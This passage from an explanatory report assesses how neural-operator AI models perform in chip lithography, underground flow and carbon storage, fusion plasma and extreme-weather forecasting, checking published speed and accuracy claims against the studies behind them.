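| Edge violations, metal | 139.6 | 128.8 | 45.6 |
| Edge violations, vias | 165.2 | 288.5 | 2.7 |
| Wrongly printed area, metal (µm²) | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Wrongly printed area, vias (µm²) | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| Area sensitive to process changes, metal (µm²) | 1.02 | 1.15 | 1.13 |
| Area sensitive to process changes, vias (µm²) | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
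| Area processed per second, all layouts (µm²) | 0.01 | 0.22 | 138.9 |

An edge violation is a checkpoint where the printed edge lies too far from the intended one. The sensitive area is the part of the layout that prints under some conditions but not others, for example when the focus drifts.

The results for vias are excellent, but those for metal, which has more complicated shapes, are less clear. On metal, the network cut edge violations to a third, but its masks were about 10% more sensitive to process changes than the original optimiser's. The self-training loop may be partly responsible, because it chose masks only by their error under ideal conditions. On a standard contest score that combines edge violations and sensitivity, the network beat the original optimiser by 25% on vias and by less than 1% on metal, where it did worse on three of the ten layouts. The slides include only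 the via result, which they give as 57 times fewer edge violations, although the two averages they list, 165.2 and 2.7, give a ratio of about 61.

Some of the advantage probably comes from how the team ran the two older programs. Neither could handle more than a 2-micrometre tile, so the researchers cut each test layout into 25 overlapping tiles and joined the results, which can leave errors at the seams. The overlaps also meant the programs processed 100 square micrometres to cover 36. All the quality figures come from simulated prints, not real wafers.

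Later accounts give conflicting speed figures. In the study's measurements, the network was 631 times faster than A2-ILT and 13,890 times faster than the original optimiser. At those speeds, one layer of a square centimetre of chip would take the network about 8 days, compared with 14 years for A2-ILT and 317 years for the original optimiser on the same hardware. *How Do We Build AI to Push the Frontiers of Scientific Discovery?* (Anandkumar, 2026) cites the same study for better masks produced "six times faster", but her slides give 600 times, so the six may be a slip. These comparisons are of little use to a chip maker, because both competing programs were academic.

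The group also worked on the forward task in *Generic Lithography Modeling with Dual-band Optics-Inspired Neural Networks* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2022). Their model combined a Fourier branch for the wider surroundings with a branch for local detail. Anandkumar reports that it ran 85 times faster than conventional simulators and lost less than 1% in accuracy. Tile borders caused problems here as well, because the light at a border depends on shapes outside the tile. When the team allowed for this in a full-chip test, the overlap between predicted and simulated patterns rose from 92% to 98%.

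### Conventional lithography software has become faster

Since then, chip makers have begun to run conventional lithography calculations on graphics chips. Nvidia sells a software library, cuLitho, for this purpose. In 2024, Nvidia reported that in tests with TSMC, the largest contract chip maker, cuLitho had sped up the work 45-fold for masks with curved shapes and nearly 60-fold for traditional ones. It said that 350 systems with its H100 chips could replace 40,000 with ordinary processors. In 2025, Nvidia advertised a speed-up of up to 25 times on its newer Blackwell chips.

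The gain in production is much smaller. Nvidia (2026) announced in June that TSMC was using cuLitho, and said it improved cost-effectiveness or cycle time by 20 to 50% for the same total cost of ownership. The company did not explain why the gain was smaller, but price is a likely reason. If one graphics system does the work of 114 ordinary ones but costs nearly as much as all of them, the factory saves space and power but not much money. A neural operator would also run on expensive graphics chips, so a 600-fold speed-up over an academic program could likewise bring a much smaller gain in production.

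Nvidia has also tried adding a learned model to cuLitho. The model proposes a nearly perfect mask, and conventional physics-based methods then work out the final one. Nvidia reported in 2024 that this made the process twice as fast again. A twofold speedup is far smaller than a 631-fold one, but it is a more realistic guide to what a factory would gain. If the conventional finishing step takes half as long as the original calculation, the whole process can be at most twice as fast, however quick the network is. To do better, a chip maker would have to trust the network's masks enough to shorten that step or leave it out.

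### Which manufacturing steps the August 2026 model might serve

Accelerated Understanding has not published a lithography result for the August 2026 model or said it intends to use the model for lithography. The model's capacity of 5 trillion pixels would be ample for the task. At one pixel per square nanometre, it would cover 5 square millimetres of a mask, about 139,000 times the area of a test layout in the 2022 study. This would remove most of the seams between tiles. But light from one shape has little direct effect beyond a micrometre or two, so engineers can already get good results with modest, overlapping tiles, and the extra capacity may be less useful here than in other fields.

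A model that covers more physics might help more with what the simple formula leaves out. The formula treats the mask as flat, but at a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, the mask's absorbing layer is several wavelengths thick and its edges cast shadows. The equations for light are well known, so the company could use a solver to generate training data for these effects. The resist is harder, because chip makers tune their resist models to measurements from their own wafers. Anandkumar calls the lack of data a critical challenge for AI in lithography, since chips take a long time to design and companies guard their designs.

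Etching and deposition, which remove and add material, look like a better match for a model of many kinds of physics. Both often take place in reactors where gas flow, heat, electric fields and plasma (electrically charged gas) all interact. Other companies have already started on these steps:

- Engineers at the memory maker SK hynix have built learned models of etching that cut simulations from hours to milliseconds, according to Nvidia's *Using AI Physics for Technology Computer-Aided Design Simulations*.
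- Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, runs some of its process simulations up to 35 times faster on Nvidia hardware. It then uses the data to build learned models that respond almost instantly when an engineer changes a setting.

Accelerated Understanding has not named etching or deposition as a target. In October 2026, Anandkumar told Business Standard that the company was already working with chip makers, mainly on new designs. She would not name the chip makers.

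## Energy: underground resources and fusion plasma

Energy is the other industry Accelerated Understanding plans to sell to first. The company wants its model to design energy systems and to analyze geological data, for instance to find geothermal heat and critical minerals such as the lithium used in batteries. Summify doesn't specify which energy systems. Business Standard lists cleaner energy among the examples of Anandkumar's work but mentions no customers in the energy industry.

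Researchers have spent several years working on neural operators for underground flow and fusion plasma. Their results give some idea of what the August 2026 model might do for an energy company.

### Flow through rock

Most underground energy projects move a fluid through rock. A geothermal plant pumps up hot water and often returns it, cooled, through a second well, while a storage project injects carbon dioxide. The fluid squeezes through tiny connected pores at a rate given by Darcy's law:

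flow rate = permeability × pressure gradient / viscosity

The flow rate is the volume of fluid that crosses each square metre of rock per second, so it has units of speed. The pressure gradient is the change in pressure per metre, and viscosity is the fluid's resistance to flowing. Permeability measures how easily fluid flows through the rock.

A good sandstone has a permeability of about 10⁻¹³ square metres, or 100 millidarcies in the unit geologists use. If the pressure falls by 1 bar over 100 metres, water at 55 °C flows through this rock at about 6 metres a year. In rock with a thousandth of the permeability, the same pressure drop moves the water only 6 millimetres a year. The two kinds of rock can lie within a few metres of each other.

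For a single fluid in steady flow, Darcy's law leads to an equation of the same form as the one for a chip's settled temperatures. Pressure replaces temperature, and permeability divided by viscosity replaces thermal conductivity.

But a chip designer knows what every layer is made of and where it is, whereas a geologist can measure permeability directly only where somebody has drilled. In a reservoir that may be 10 kilometres long and 10 wide, ten wells, each 20 centimetres across, sample about a third of a square metre, or 3 billionths of the area.

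The gaps can ruin a project. Suppose a geothermal plant pumps its cooled water back underground 500 metres from the hot-water well. A cubic metre of water holds about 1.6 times as much heat as a cubic metre of wet sandstone, so at the flow rate above, the cold front advances about 10 metres a year and arrives after 50 years. If a streak of rock ten times as permeable connects the two wells, cold water could arrive in as little as five years. The warm rock on either side would delay it somewhat, but the plant would still lose much of its output decades early.

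### Inferring the rock from measurements

If an engineer knows the rock's permeability everywhere, a solver can predict the pressures and flows. Exploration requires the reverse calculation, called inversion, which infers the rock's properties from measurements at the wells and the surface. Los Alamos National Laboratory, which has a project to map the underground with AI, says geophysical data give only "an inkling of what's going on".

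Inversion often has several answers. Suppose two wells have two equal stretches of rock between them. The flow depends on the sum of the two resistances, 1/k₁ + 1/k₂, where k₁ and k₂ are the permeabilities. If both stretches have 100 millidarcies, the sum is 0.02. If one has 60 and the other 300, the sum is also 0.02, in either order. The steady pressures and flows at the two wells would be identical in all three cases. A third well halfway between them would distinguish the three cases, because 50% of the pressure drop would occur before that point in the uniform rock, and 83% or 17% in the others. A realistic map has millions of cells, and a great many maps can fit the same data.

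Engineers therefore look for many maps that fit the measurements. They can generate random maps that agree with the wells and the known geology, simulate the flow through each, and keep the ones that reproduce the measurements. If one map in a hundred passes, finding 100 usable maps takes 10,000 simulations. More efficient methods adjust each map to reduce the mismatch, much as inverse design does with a lithography mask, but they still require many simulations.

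A neural operator can replace the solver in this loop. *Learned coupled inversion for carbon sequestration monitoring and forecasting* took this approach with Fourier neural operators in 2022. The faster model finds the maps that fit sooner, but only more measurements or better geological knowledge can narrow the choice among them. Some maps will also pass because the network's prediction for them is wrong, so a careful engineer would run the solver on the 100 that pass, which is still far less work than running it 10,000 times.

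### Carbon dioxide storage on nested grids

The most impressive underground result is for the first task, predicting flow through rock whose properties are already known. In *Real-time High-resolution CO2 Geological Storage Prediction using Nested Fourier Neural Operators*, Wen, Li and colleagues (2022) modelled up to 30 years of carbon dioxide injection into deep rock containing salty water. Anandkumar was one of the six authors.

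A storage company needs to know how far the gas will spread and how much the pressure will rise, since too much pressure can damage the rock that holds the gas in. These predictions need very different grids, because a reliable estimate of the gas plume can require cells only one or two metres across, while the rise in pressure can extend hundreds of kilometres.

The researchers used five nested grids. The coarsest covers the whole reservoir, and four increasingly fine ones surround each well. The smallest cells are 80 times narrower and 10 times thinner than the largest. Each grid has its own Fourier neural operator for pressure, and the four finer grids have another for gas saturation, the share of the pore space that gas fills. The coarsest grid doesn't need one because the gas never spreads that far. The nine networks run from coarse to fine, and each finer one uses the coarser prediction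 for its region to set the conditions at the region's edges.

A conventional solver provided 2,408 training examples for the coarsest grid and 5,916 for the finer ones. The examples covered one to four wells and a wide range of depths, temperatures, injection rates and permeability maps. On 250 new cases, the average error was 0.5% for pressure and 1.8% for gas saturation, only slightly worse than on the training examples. The largest errors in saturation were at the edges of the plume, where the solver's results also contain numerical artefacts.

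Each prediction took 0.025 to 0.085 seconds. Wen and colleagues report that the networks were 400,000 times faster than ECLIPSE, a leading commercial solver, with one well and 700,000 times faster with four. This implies that ECLIPSE took about three hours for the simplest cases and more than 16 for the hardest.

As a demonstration, the team generated 1,000 permeability maps for a project with four wells and predicted the plume and pressure for each. The networks took 2.8 seconds, while a solver would have taken nearly two years. At 0.085 seconds each, the maps would have taken 85 seconds, so the team probably ran many at once. A developer can use the range of plume sizes to decide how much land to lease, and the range of pressures to judge whether an injection plan is safe.

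If each coarse example came from one run of average length, though, generating the training data took the solver more than two and a half years of running time, longer than the two-year assessment would have taken. A computing cluster can do many of these runs at once. The networks are worth training because they also work for other reservoirs within the range of their training.

The team measured all the errors against a solver's answer. It drew its 1,000 maps from assumed statistics and did not fit them to measurements from a real site, so it did not solve the harder half of the underground problem, which is working out the map from such measurements.

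The August 2026 model probably wouldn't need the nesting. Its 5 trillion numbers would cover a region 100 kilometres square and 100 metres thick with a point every 2 metres, with values for pressure and gas at 20 moments in time. But even one training example with 125 billion cells would be hard to produce with a solver. No survey measures permeability every 2 metres either, so most of the detail about the rock would be guesswork, however well the model predicted the flow.

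### Geothermal heat and critical minerals

Later work models conditions closer to those in real rock. *Fourier Neural Operator based surrogates for CO2 storage in realistic geologies* appeared in 2025. *Learning and Inferring Multiphase Flow Dynamics in Porous Media* (2026) covers both prediction and inference for FluidFlower, a laboratory experiment in which researchers inject carbon dioxide into a glass-fronted tank of sand and water. The glass lets them see where the gas goes, which nobody can do two kilometres underground.

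Gege Wen, who led the storage study, has since co-founded the company EarthFlow AI. In *Scaling Physics Intelligence for the Earth's Subsurface*, Wen (2026) writes that her team's models can forecast the long-term performance of geothermal wells. She recalls simulations that took weeks, models that engineers calibrated by hand, and exploratory wells that succeeded about half the time. Her team's standalone web tool for carbon storage, ccsnet.ai, has about 200 users a month. She says such work still has to be scaled up for industry.

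Forecasting how a known geothermal field will behave is close to what neural operators have already done for carbon dioxide. Finding a new field is harder because the developer has only scattered measurements of the ground. Portland State University's *How do you bet millions on heat you cannot measure?* describes a system that predicts underground temperature and recommends where to measure next. The system also converts the uncertainty in temperature into a range of energy prices, which is more useful to an investor than a range of temperatures.

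Other companies already use AI to explore for underground resources. A news report quoted in Human Progress' *Geothermal company makes big discovery using AI* credits Zanskar with finding a geothermal system in western Nevada that showed no signs at the surface. Computer models pointed to unusually high heat flow at the site, then Zanskar's AI prediction engine helped narrow down the options, so the company drilled fewer bad wells. Accelerated Understanding would have to improve on results like this to win exploration work.

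Mineral exploration is even less like solving a known equation. *Artificial Intelligence for Mineral Exploration* (Bennamoun, 2026) describes a task that combines geophysical surveys, chemical samples, satellite images, geological maps and written reports. Examples of deposits are extremely scarce. Reliable examples of barren ground are also hard to get, because a place without a known deposit may never have been drilled. Patterns also vary by region, so a model that works in one may fail in another.

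Physics can still help, because many ores formed where hot fluids dissolved metals, carried them through the rock and deposited them elsewhere. Murray's *New AI model could improve critical mineral discovery and recovery* describes a physics-informed neural network that predicts how fluids and chemicals move underground, which could guide the extraction of critical minerals. A good simulator could also rule out deposits that no plausible flow would have produced. But "sifting geological data" also means reading old drilling reports and reconciling surveys that disagree, and Accelerated Understanding has published no evidence that its model can do that.

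### Fusion in Anandkumar's earlier work

Fusion comes up often in accounts of Anandkumar's research, but the company has not named it as a product. Neither Dastin nor Summify mentions it. The phrase "designing energy systems" could include fusion reactors, but it could equally mean turbines or batteries.

The most common type of experimental fusion reactor is the tokamak, a ring-shaped chamber in which magnetic fields hold a plasma away from the walls. In a power plant, the plasma would have to be hotter than 100 million degrees. A large electric current running through the plasma helps confine it. In a disruption, the plasma becomes unstable and loses its heat within milliseconds, and the current then collapses. The heat can melt parts of the wall, and the collapsing current puts large forces on the machine. Operators would like a warning early enough to steer the plasma back to a stable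 state or shut it down gently.

According to Latent Space, a few thousand samples are enough to predict plasma disruptions, a million times faster than traditional simulation. *Plasma Surrogate Modelling using Fourier Neural Operators* (Gopakumar, Pamela and colleagues, 2023), which Anandkumar co-authored, reports the same speed-up. But that study modelled simplified blobs of plasma and images from cameras inside a tokamak, and didn't predict disruptions.

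The blobs, which drift outwards across a flat square one metre wide, are a simplified version of the filaments that burst from the edge of a real plasma. JOREK, an established plasma solver, simulated them with all magnetic fields and currents set to zero. A disruption involves the collapse of a current, so these simulations could not have contained one.

For the hardest version, with up to ten blobs at different temperatures, the network trained on 1,500 simulations. Its mean squared error was 0.000133 on a scale from −1 to 1, or a typical error of about 0.6% of the full range. This is very accurate, although much of the square is nearly empty background that is easy to predict. The network blurred the finer features.

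Each JOREK simulation took about 350 core-hours, or roughly seven hours on the 48 cores used for this set. The network took 0.03 seconds, which is nearly a million times faster, but JOREK's time covers 200 snapshots and the network's covers only the first 50. The network also needs the first ten snapshots as input, and for a new case these have to come from JOREK. JOREK would therefore still have to run for a fifth of the period the network covers, making the whole job only about five times faster. A network that started from a single snapshot would largely avoid this limit.

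The researchers stopped at 50 snapshots, or 75 microseconds, because the predictions drift. The network predicts five snapshots at a time and uses them as input for the next five, so each error affects all later predictions. A version trained to predict all 200 snapshots soon produced incoherent noise. When Gopakumar and colleagues tested the network outside its training range, on 13 blobs that were wider and up to twice as intense as any in training, only its earliest predictions were right.

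#### Camera images from a real tokamak

The second half of the study used images from MAST, a tokamak in Britain. A camera took a frame every 1.2 milliseconds, and the network predicted the next ten frames from the previous ten. It took 6 milliseconds to predict those ten frames, which covered 12 milliseconds, so it could keep up with the experiment. Since real frames kept arriving, the network never used its own predictions as input, and the errors did not accumulate as they had with the blobs.

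For the camera facing the centre of the machine, the network was trained on 50 plasma runs and tested on five similar ones. The typical error was about 2% of the brightness range. For a second camera, facing the exhaust region, the study gives two conflicting figures, equivalent to about 3% and 0.7%. In both views, the network predicted the overall shape of the plasma well but smoothed away the thin filaments.

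The network is still some way from controlling a reactor. It had no information about the magnet currents or the heating, so an operator could not use it to predict the effects of changing them. The researchers planned to add those inputs, which would make its forecasts more useful.

### Why turbulence needed a second network

Plasma in a reactor is turbulent, and turbulence is hard for a Fourier neural operator to model. Kacmaz, Huerta and Haas (2025) tested this in *Resolving Turbulent Magnetohydrodynamics*, using the Frontier supercomputer to train physics-informed neural operators on a two-dimensional magnetised fluid. They used 800 simulations for each of seven levels of turbulence. They set the level by the Reynolds number, a measure of a fluid's tendency to keep swirling relative to the friction that damps it.

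In Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Frontier trains AI to model cosmic storms*, Kacmaz says that "turbulence lives in the tiny details". As turbulence grows, more of the energy moves into the fine waves that Fourier layers discard. These networks kept only eight waves in each direction, and their predictions became increasingly smooth, especially for the magnetic field.

The researchers added a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many AI image generators. It starts from random noise and removes the noise step by step, guided by the neural operator's smooth prediction of the large-scale flow, to produce plausible small eddies. The diffusion model only has to learn the details missing from that prediction.

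| Reynolds number | Error of the neural operator alone | Error with the diffusion model |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| 250 | 7.9% | 2.1% |
| 500 | 16.8% | 3.3% |
| 750 | 21.3% | 10.0% |
| 1,000 | 25.5% | 10.3% |
| 3,000 | 32.7% | 15.9% |
| 10,000 | 39.1% | 20.5% |

The second network adds nothing in smooth flow. In strong turbulence it halves the error to 20%, which is still too large to predict where a particular eddy will be. The combined model is better at reproducing overall statistics, such as how much energy the eddies of each size contain, and that may be enough for many questions about a reactor.

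Each pair of networks was trained at one level of turbulence and worked poorly at levels far from it. The pair trained at a Reynolds number of 1,000 had an error above 85% at 100, because it added turbulent detail to a flow that should have been smooth. At 900, the neural operator alone had an error of about 40%, which the diffusion model reduced to 13%. A single network trained on all seven levels might do better, and would be closer to what Accelerated Understanding intends.

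The August 2026 model's enormous input doesn't solve the problem by itself, because a network can take in a very fine grid and still discard the fine waves. Kacmaz and colleagues also worked only in two dimensions, and they warn that turbulence behaves differently in three. Oak Ridge National Laboratory describes fusion reactors as an application the team hopes to reach.

Three-dimensional training data may soon be much easier to obtain. EconoTimes' *Nvidia introduces fusion simulation software in US energy work* (2026) reports that Nvidia's new cuPlasma software cut a simulation with 2.2 billion cells from four months on 60 conventional systems to just over four days on 60 of the company's newest graphics processors. A faster solver reduces the time a surrogate can save, but it also reduces the time needed to generate the surrogate's training data. Run one after another, a hundred training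 simulations would take 33 years at four months each, and a little over one year at four days each.

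## Extreme weather

The founders told Dastin that their model could also predict extreme weather. Of the model's proposed uses, this one has the longest record, but that record comes from FourCastNet, a family of earlier neural operators that Anandkumar and colleagues at Nvidia, Caltech and elsewhere have developed since 2022. Accelerated Understanding has not published a weather forecast from the August 2026 model. The model that Business Standard says weather agencies have "embraced" is FourCastNet, and "embraced" is a strong word even for that. Anandkumar describes agencies such as the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) as hosting AI models alongside their traditional forecasts so that people can compare the two.

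### How a conventional forecast works

A forecast has to start from the present state of the whole atmosphere, which nobody can measure completely. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) explains how the centre fills the gaps by combining measurements from satellites, weather stations and aircraft with a recent short-range forecast, a process called data assimilation. The result, called the analysis, gives the wind, temperature, humidity and pressure at every point on a three-dimensional grid. A numerical solver then moves this state forward in short time steps, using the equations for air motion, heat and moisture. The centre's solver, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), has a grid spacing of about 9 kilometres. Most clouds are smaller than that, so the solver represents their average effect with approximate formulas.

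The atmosphere is chaotic, so small errors in the analysis grow. An error that doubles every two days is 128 times as large after two weeks. The centre therefore also runs an ensemble, a set of 50 forecasts with slightly different starting states. If 10 of the 50 predict a storm in a certain city, the forecast probability is 20%.

### Six-hour steps from 40 years of weather

FourCastNet learns from ERA5, a record of past weather that ECMWF made by applying one modern data assimilation system to decades of observations. Each training example is a pair of snapshots of the global atmosphere six hours apart, and the network learns to predict the second from the first. To forecast further ahead, it takes its own prediction as the next input, so a 15-day forecast takes 60 steps. It still needs an analysis from a weather centre to start each forecast.

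At one snapshot every six hours, 37 years of ERA5 contain about 54,000 examples, far fewer than language models are trained on. Anandkumar suggests two reasons why this is enough. First, a solver helped produce ERA5, so the data already has physics built into it. Second, hurricanes have a distinctive signature, warm ocean air rising into the storm, that a network may be able to learn from a few cases.

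The original version had trouble predicting storm intensity. *FourCastNet* (2022) describes a 100-member ensemble for Hurricane Michael, which grew from a tropical depression to a Category 5 hurricane and reached land within about 72 hours in October 2018. The ensemble predicted that the storm would strengthen but underestimated a sharp pressure drop between 36 and 48 hours. The developers suspected that the network lacked information about some of the processes involved and that a finer grid would help.

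### Why the waves have to fit a sphere

ERA5's grid has a point every quarter of a degree, in 721 rows of 1,440 points. Adjacent points in a row are 28 kilometres apart at the equator but about 120 metres apart in the row next to a pole. An ordinary Fourier layer treats this map as a flat rectangle with its opposite edges joined, so it gets distances near the poles wrong and treats the North and South Poles as adjacent. The error in one step is small, but each step starts from the previous step's output, and Anandkumar says that models which assume a rectangular map build up distortions near the poles until the forecast collapses.

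Later versions of FourCastNet use spherical harmonics, the natural waves of a sphere. Any field u on the globe is a sum of them:

u(θ, φ) = Σ aₗₘ Yₗₘ(θ, φ)

The angles θ and φ give the position, and aₗₘ is the strength of the wave Yₗₘ. The number l sets how fine the wave is, with a wavelength of roughly 40,000 kilometres divided by l, and m sets how its peaks and troughs are arranged. A spherical layer multiplies each strength by a learned weight that depends only on l:

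a′ₗₘ = wₗ aₗₘ

Rotating the globe mixes only waves with the same l, and the layer gives them all the same weight. It therefore treats a weather pattern the same way wherever it is, and the poles are no longer a special case. Conventional forecasters have long known about this advantage, and the IFS also does part of its calculation with spherical harmonics.

### FourCastNet 3

The current version, described in *FourCastNet 3* (Bonev, Kurth and colleagues, 2025), forecasts global weather at quarter-degree resolution in six-hour steps. It has one spherical-harmonic block for every four blocks of local filters, which use only data from around each point. This mixture gave the best forecasts in the paper's experiments.

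It also produces an ensemble directly. At each step, the network receives the current state uₙ, the time tₙ and a set of random patterns zₙ that vary over the globe at several sizes and speeds:

uₙ₊₁ = F(uₙ, tₙ, zₙ)

Fifty runs with different random patterns give fifty different forecasts. To make their spread realistic, the researchers trained the network on a measure called the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), for which lower is better:

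CRPS = average |member − outcome| − ½ × average |member − member|

The second average covers all pairs of members, including each member with itself. Suppose three members predict 30, 32 and 34 degrees and the outcome is 33. The first average is 1.67 and half the second is 0.89, so the score is 0.78. Three members that all predict 32 have the same mean but get a worse score of 1.00. The measure favors a spread that matches the forecast's real uncertainty, but too wide a spread raises the first average enough to cancel the benefit.

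If each place is scored separately, shuffling the ensemble members independently at every point would leave the scores unchanged but turn the weather maps into nonsense. Bonev and colleagues therefore also applied the CRPS to the strengths of the spherical harmonics, which describe how the weather at different places fits together.

Training used ERA5 data from 1980 to 2016 and about 90,000 hours of GPU time, most of it in a 78-hour run on 1,024 Nvidia H100s. The network was too large to train on one GPU, so the team split the globe across 4 to 16 GPUs.

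The finished network takes far less computing power to run. The table compares it with the IFS and with GenCast, a leading AI ensemble model from Google DeepMind.

| Model | Resolution | Time for one 15-day forecast | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| FourCastNet 3 | 0.25°, 6-hour steps | 60 seconds | One Nvidia H100 |
| GenCast | 0.25°, 12-hour steps | 8 minutes | One Google TPU v5 |
| IFS | 9 km | About 1 hour | 96 AMD processors |

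Bonev and colleagues put the speed-up over the IFS at about 60 times, whereas Anandkumar writes of AI forecasts tens of thousands of times faster than conventional ones. Part of the gap comes from how the speed-up is counted, since the IFS uses 5,760 times as much processor time if one H100 counts as one processor. Resolution also affects the comparison, because a solver on a 28-kilometre grid would need only about a thirtieth of the work of one on a 9-kilometre grid. But the coarser solver would also be less accurate, and FourCastNet 3 beats the 9-kilometre solver despite using the coarser grid.

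The team tested 50-member ensembles on weather from 2020, starting a new forecast every 12 hours. FourCastNet 3 had better CRPS values than the IFS ensemble and nearly matched GenCast. The spread of FourCastNet 3's ensemble was slightly too wide on the first day, then too narrow for a while, and later about right. Fifteen days ahead, the strength of waves of every size was still within about 20% of ERA5's, so the maps had not blurred. The network doesn't predict rain, a serious gap for flood forecasters, though the developers planned to add it.

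FourCastNet 3 did less well in an outside test on tropical cyclones. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compared the forecast positions of 106 storms from 2021 to 2023. FourCastNet 3 did better than the IFS ensemble on 58% of them. GenCast did better than the IFS ensemble on 68% and better than FourCastNet 3 on 62%. However, FourCastNet 3 had the smaller average error in peak wind for about the first six days.

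FourCastNet 3 stays stable for 60 days and produces a forecast of that length in under four minutes. Anandkumar writes that FourCastNet can run for months or years, whereas other AI weather models break down over long forecasts. ECMWF now has an AI model for much shorter forecasts, of up to six weeks, which Snell (2026) describes in *AIFS-SUBS*. It moves in 24-hour steps, so errors have fewer chances to accumulate, and it matches the skill of the centre's conventional ensemble from the second week to the sixth.

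### Large ensembles and rare events

An ensemble of 50 forecasts is too small for rare events. If a disastrous storm has a 1% chance of happening, there is a 60% chance that none of the 50 forecasts will show it. In an ensemble of 1,000, about ten forecasts should show it, give or take three, and the chance that none will is about 1 in 23,000. Producing 1,000 FourCastNet 3 forecasts takes about 17 hours on one H100, or 20 minutes on 50 H100s. A centre would need 96,000 processors to produce 1,000 IFS forecasts in an hour.

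Researchers at NVIDIA and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory have used spherical neural operators in this way. According to NVIDIA's *Predict Extreme Weather Events in Minutes Without a Supercomputer*, their Huge Ensembles tool draws on 27,000 years of simulated weather and covers events such as long heatwaves and once-a-century hurricanes. Google DeepMind's cyclone model can produce 1,000-member ensembles, and *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* reports that these capture rare events better than the usual 50 members.

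However, extra members are no help if the model cannot produce the event at all.

### Cyclones removed from the training data

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* A gray swan is an event that is physically possible but so rare that it is missing from the historical record. The researchers created artificial ones by deleting strong cyclones from the training data of FourCastNet, using a version older than FourCastNet 3.

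Researchers removed from the training data every snapshot in which the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals, roughly the level of a Category 3 storm. This eliminated about a quarter of the data. For comparison, they trained other networks on the full data and on a set missing a random quarter but no strong storms. They then tested all three kinds of network on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023, with pressures below 970 hectopascals.

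For Hurricane Lee in 2023, almost all the forecasts from the two comparison networks showed the storm's pressure falling below 970 hPa, though about a day late. The network trained without strong storms predicted that Lee would weaken and then slowly recover, with its pressure staying above 980 hPa for all five days. Anandkumar cites Lee as one of FourCastNet's successes, which can be consistent with this result because the ordinary FourCastNet had similar storms to learn from.

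The pattern held for all 20 cyclones. Across 5,100 forecasts, the network trained without strong storms never reached the lowest pressures that occurred. A few forecasts fell to 970 hPa, but only because the calculation had become unstable. The network performed about as well as the other networks on everyday weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of strong ones, so a forecaster could not have predicted the failure from its usual scores.

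The network could also apply some of what it learned about strong storms in one region to another. When its training data left out strong storms from only the western Pacific or only the North Atlantic, it could still predict many Category 5 storms in that region. For 3 of the 13 western Pacific storms, it did about as well as the network trained on the full data. But the strong storms outside the tropics that remained in the training data did not help, probably because different physics drives them.

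In April 2024, a storm brought 60 millimetres of rain in 12 hours to the area around Dubai, nearly twice the previous maximum there in the training data. In *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026) found that two AI models, GraphCast and ECMWF's AIFS, predicted more than 50 millimetres five days ahead, while a third, FuXi, predicted less than that maximum. Their analysis suggests that the two successful models had learned from similar storms with as much rain elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere. They found no evidence that the models had extrapolated from weaker storms.

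### Forecasts of record-breaking heat, cold and wind

Deleting data is an artificial test, so other researchers have looked at real record-breaking weather. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) collected every case in 2018 and 2020 in which the temperature or wind at a grid point went beyond its 1979–2017 range for that month. There were 162,751 heat records in 2020. At nearly all lead times, the IFS's single high-resolution forecast was more accurate on records than the AI models GraphCast, FuXi and Pangu-Weather. The AI models predicted too few records, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models have trouble extrapolating.

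These AI models give a single forecast and are trained to minimise squared error, which pushes their forecasts toward the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose there is a 30% chance of 43 degrees and a 70% chance of 38, and the record is 40. The best forecast by squared error is 39.5, so the model won't predict a record, however well it represents the situation. An ensemble can show the 30% chance of a record.

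Two studies from October 2026 compared AI ensembles with conventional ones, and the AI models performed better. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) examined heat over land in 2022. It included a version of the IFS ensemble with a standard statistical correction, since weather services rarely issue raw output.

| Ensemble | Heat records hotter than every member | Improvement over the IFS in predicting whether a record would fall, three days ahead |
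|---|---|---|
| IFS | 39–45% | – |
| IFS with correction | 9–16% | 14% |
| GenCast | 11–21% | 21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | 24% |

WeatherNext 2 is a newer Google DeepMind model. The correction eliminates most of the IFS's complete misses but also makes it predict too many records, so the AI models' probabilities are still better.

*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) tested four AI ensembles against thresholds set increasingly far beyond the old records. The AI models beat the IFS ensemble on heat and cold at almost every margin. Their lead on heat grew with the margin, partly because the IFS predicted too many extreme records. For wind, their advantage shrank as the margin and the lead time increased. The test grid's cells were about 170 kilometres wide at the equator, far too coarse to resolve the core of a cyclone.

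The choice of score explains much of the disagreement. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) found that physics-based models usually win when researchers look only at extremes that happened, and AI models usually win when false alarms count heavily. It also found that the two kinds of forecast contained similar amounts of information. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) used a score designed to separate a forecast's information from its biases, and rated GraphCast and FuXi above the physics-based model in most settings, even at record-breaking thresholds.

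These findings don't overturn the cyclone experiment. A record at one grid point is often ordinary weather somewhere else, so a model can learn about it from other regions, as in Dubai, whereas the experiment removed strong cyclones worldwide from the training data. Cyclone intensity is also still hard for the newest models to predict. On 41 storms from 2025, Chalumeau and colleagues found that WeatherNext 2 predicted positions better than the IFS ensemble about 90% of the time but tended to underestimate peak winds. Neither of the October studies of records included FourCastNet 3, so the good results for AI ensembles come from competing models.

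### Adding physics to the data

Anandkumar accepts much of the objection. She writes that some AI weather models cannot forecast gray swans, that true extrapolation from data alone may be impossible, and that physics has to supplement the data. She also says a few successes with recent hurricanes don't settle the matter.

Cyclones offer a simple physical rule to start with. Above the layer of air near the surface, the inward push of the pressure in a cyclone roughly balances the outward effects of the circling wind and the Earth's rotation:

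g ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV

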